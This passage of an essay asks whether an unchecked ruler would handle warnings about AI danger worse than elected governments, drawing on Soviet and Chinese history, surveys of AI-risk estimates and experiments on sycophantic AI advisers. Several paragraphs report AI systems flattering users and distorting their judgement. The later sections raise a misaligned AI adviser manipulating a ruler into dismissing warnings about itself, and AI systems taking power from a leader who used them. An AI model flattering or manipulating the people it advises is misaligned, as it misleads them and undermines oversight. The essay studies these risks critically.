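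Biologists outside Lysenko's circle agreed that genes exist, and Stalin could have read this in almost any foreign textbook. AI researchers disagree far more about the danger of AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent. Half of the researchers therefore answered 5 per cent or less, and the other half must have averaged at least 27 per cent.

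AI has advanced a great deal since 2023, but researchers still disagree. The estimates Klainerman collects vary widely, even among those who are alarmed. Besides Hubinger's figure, they include about 50 per cent, with no time limit stated, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These are estimates of different things, so averaging them would be misleading.

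Stalin had to suppress a scientific consensus to get the biology he wanted. A ruler who wanted to hear that AI was safe, or that it was dangerous, would only have to choose his experts. At the public event at Harvard that gave the 2026 study its title, the audience put the risk at 50.5 per cent on average before anyone spoke. The audience was self-selected and answered a slightly differently worded question, but the gap shows how much the estimate depends on who is asked.

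Elected leaders can also pick their experts, but in an open debate those experts have to answer the ones who were passed over. Disagreement among experts does not justify complacency, because even a 5 per cent risk would be far too high to accept from an ordinary technology.

### The case for a cautious dictator

A ruler who took the danger seriously could act on it faster than any parliament. Mao ended the official campaign against sparrows with a written instruction, while American companies that agree to slow AI development together risk an antitrust suit. But a ruler who can halt a project by order can restart it just as easily or continue it in secret. His officials may also ignore a cautious order if they think he really wants results. Some Chinese cities kept killing their sparrows after the 1957 plan had exempted them.

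An unchecked ruler would have no domestic competitor, so his AI laboratories might have less reason to hurry. But officials seeking his favour can race as hard as competing companies do, as China's commune officials did with their harvest forecasts in 1958.

An unchecked ruler would still have foreign rivals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that halting the AI race would take coordination among all the relevant companies and governments, so one ruler's order would not be enough. The atomic bomb is a misleading precedent for how he would respond to those rivals. Fear of the United States made Stalin listen to his physicists, but they were telling him how to get a weapon. Experts who warn about AI mostly want developers to go more slowly, so the same fear would be a reason to ignore them. Soviet leaders heard a warning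 of that kind about hydrogen bombs in 1954 and went on building them.

Elected leaders feel this pressure as well, and Trump has repeatedly given China as a reason not to slow down. An unchecked ruler could at least sign a treaty without asking a legislature. But no newspaper or court in his country could expose him if he cheated, so rival states would have less reason to trust him and would need inspectors to check that he complied.

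An AI takeover would also take away the ruler's own power, whereas Mao still had food while peasants starved. In the interview published by Spotmedia, Harari argues that dictators have good reason to fear any machine that might overpower them. Khrushchev's reaction to his first briefing on nuclear weapons suggests that such a fear can influence a ruler who is credulous about other things.

But a ruler's self-interest will lead him to act on a warning only if he believes it. In the spring of 1941, Stalin's spies told him repeatedly that Germany was about to invade. Few people had more to lose, yet he suspected a trick to draw him into war and did not put the army on alert until the night before the invasion.

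The danger from AI would also compete for a ruler's attention with dangers that seem closer. Harari observes that autocrats have usually had most to fear from their own subordinates. A ruler who expects a coup may see obedient machines as protection, so the wish to keep power could draw him towards AI as easily as deter him. Forethought describes how a leader might use AI systems to seize power without knowing that they were misaligned, succeed for a while, and then lose power to them.

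Another reason for hope is that a future ruler might understand AI much better than Stalin understood wheat. Someone who gained power through AI would perhaps have needed less talent for intrigue and more technical foresight than past dictators, including a sense of the stakes. He might then recognize a bad safety method.

Technical ability might help a ruler judge warnings about AI, but it did not stop Qian Xuesen from miscalculating the harvest, or Song Jian from misjudging what villagers would need. Among people able to seize power with AI, those who most feared losing control of it would be the least likely to try. The one who succeeded would therefore probably have thought the risk was small, and his success would seem to prove him right. If he had also invented the method meant to keep the systems safe, he would have a personal stake in it, as Lysenko had in his theories, and the kind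 of power Stalin used to protect Lysenko from critics.

On balance, an unchecked ruler seems more likely to mishandle a warning. His advantages help only if he is cautious, and nothing in his position makes him cautious, while his power frightens testers and silences critics. A cautious dictator could still do better than a hurried democracy, especially if no visible accident had alerted the public first. But the people he rules couldn't choose a cautious leader or remove one who stopped being cautious.

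### Would AI advisers tell him the truth?

A ruler who distrusted his officials might ask an AI system instead, since it has no career to protect and no family for the police to threaten. In 2018 Harari suggested that autocrats' desire to concentrate all information in one place had been a handicap, but that AI might make it an advantage. He still thinks Soviet-style systems might work better if AI replaced the officials at the centre, because those officials could never analyse all the information they received.

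Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) expect the opposite in their *Foreign Affairs* essay *Spirals of Delusion*. They are writing about machine learning, in which a computer finds patterns in data. Officials in an autocracy falsify the data that affect their careers, so the ruler may get what the essay calls "a false appearance of consensus", which hides divisions in the country until it is too late. MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized* quotes their claim that AI can undermine autocratic regimes "by reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies".

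The essay offered little direct evidence, and Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, calls its arguments plausibility claims. Farrell also describes a study that tested a similar idea. Eddie Yang, a doctoral student, obtained a model that a Chinese social media company used to rate the political sensitivity of posts, and applied it to 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. He found that self-censorship can severely impair such a model, because people who expect punishment don't write what they think. Adding more posts of the same kind hardly improved the model, but adding uncensored posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter improved it significantly.

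A ruler might likewise have an AI system read his laboratories' test reports and tell him which projects were dangerous. If testers had left out half of the problems, the system could judge only from the rest. Yang's result suggests that adding honest research from abroad would help, but the ruler would depend on other countries' freedom to publish. If his own laboratories led the world, there might be no foreign research on systems like his.

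An AI adviser may also flatter the ruler. Developers train these systems partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. The workers in Prendergast's model learn to echo their boss in much the same way, and fear plays no part in either case.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 leading models and found that they approved of what users had done 50 per cent more often than humans did. They then asked 800 people to discuss a quarrel from their own lives with an AI. Those given a flattering version rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right than those given a non-flattering version, and were 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the flattering version more.

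Agreement can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly from what he is told, as Batista and Griffiths (2026) show in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. Suppose he sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 and guesses that the rule is "add two each time". An agreeable assistant then offers 8, 10, 12 as another example. It chose those numbers to fit his guess, so they are no evidence of whether the guess is right. If he treats them as independent evidence, he grows more confident without getting closer to the truth.

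Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to work out a rule for sets of three numbers, which was that all three were even. Only 5.9 per cent of those who worked with an ordinary chatbot found it, compared with 29.5 per cent of those who saw random examples that obeyed the rule. A ruler could make the same mistake by asking an agreeable system for more cases in which his favourite safety method worked. He would learn more from cases where the method might have failed.

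A larger experiment had more hopeful results. For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people decisions about matters such as investing or sharing money, and asked which way they were leaning before some of them consulted an AI. The AI gave 63 per cent more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, consulting it moved people away from their first leaning on average, and made them more accurate on questions that had a right answer. Apparently the one-sided advice still contained enough points people had not considered to change their views. Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82 per cent expected the AI to push people further in the direction they already favoured. A more flattering version of the AI moved people less, and they found it less useful and less enjoyable.

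People may still dislike an adviser who stands firm. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model several sets of instructions and then pressed it to accept wrong answers. It was accurate 81.9 per cent of the time when told to put accuracy before agreement, 59.6 per cent with no special instructions, and 8.7 per cent when told to agree. In trials with about 400 people, users rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. How often users changed their opinions did not differ significantly between versions, so a flattering AI did not always do measurable harm.

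None of these experiments involved a head of state or a decision that could kill anyone. The participants also could not change the AI, whereas a ruler could have a blunt AI adviser altered. Naveed and Fain changed theirs using only written instructions, while Mao had to turn the whole party leadership against Peng Dehuai to get rid of him. The ruler might then lose patience with the humans who still disagreed with him, which would fit the finding stated in the title of *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026).

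A misaligned AI adviser would be more dangerous than a flatterer, because it might try to persuade the ruler to dismiss a warning about itself. Harari says an AI would need to manipulate "just a single paranoid individual" to take over an authoritarian system.

Legislators, judges and journalists elsewhere could resist such an AI, but they would be less able to if they all relied on similar systems. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the question from the 2023 survey. The median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent lay between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, a far narrower range than human experts gave. The models probably learned from much of the same writing, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it looks, and a president, a senator and a judge who each consulted a different model might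 wrongly think they had three independent opinions.
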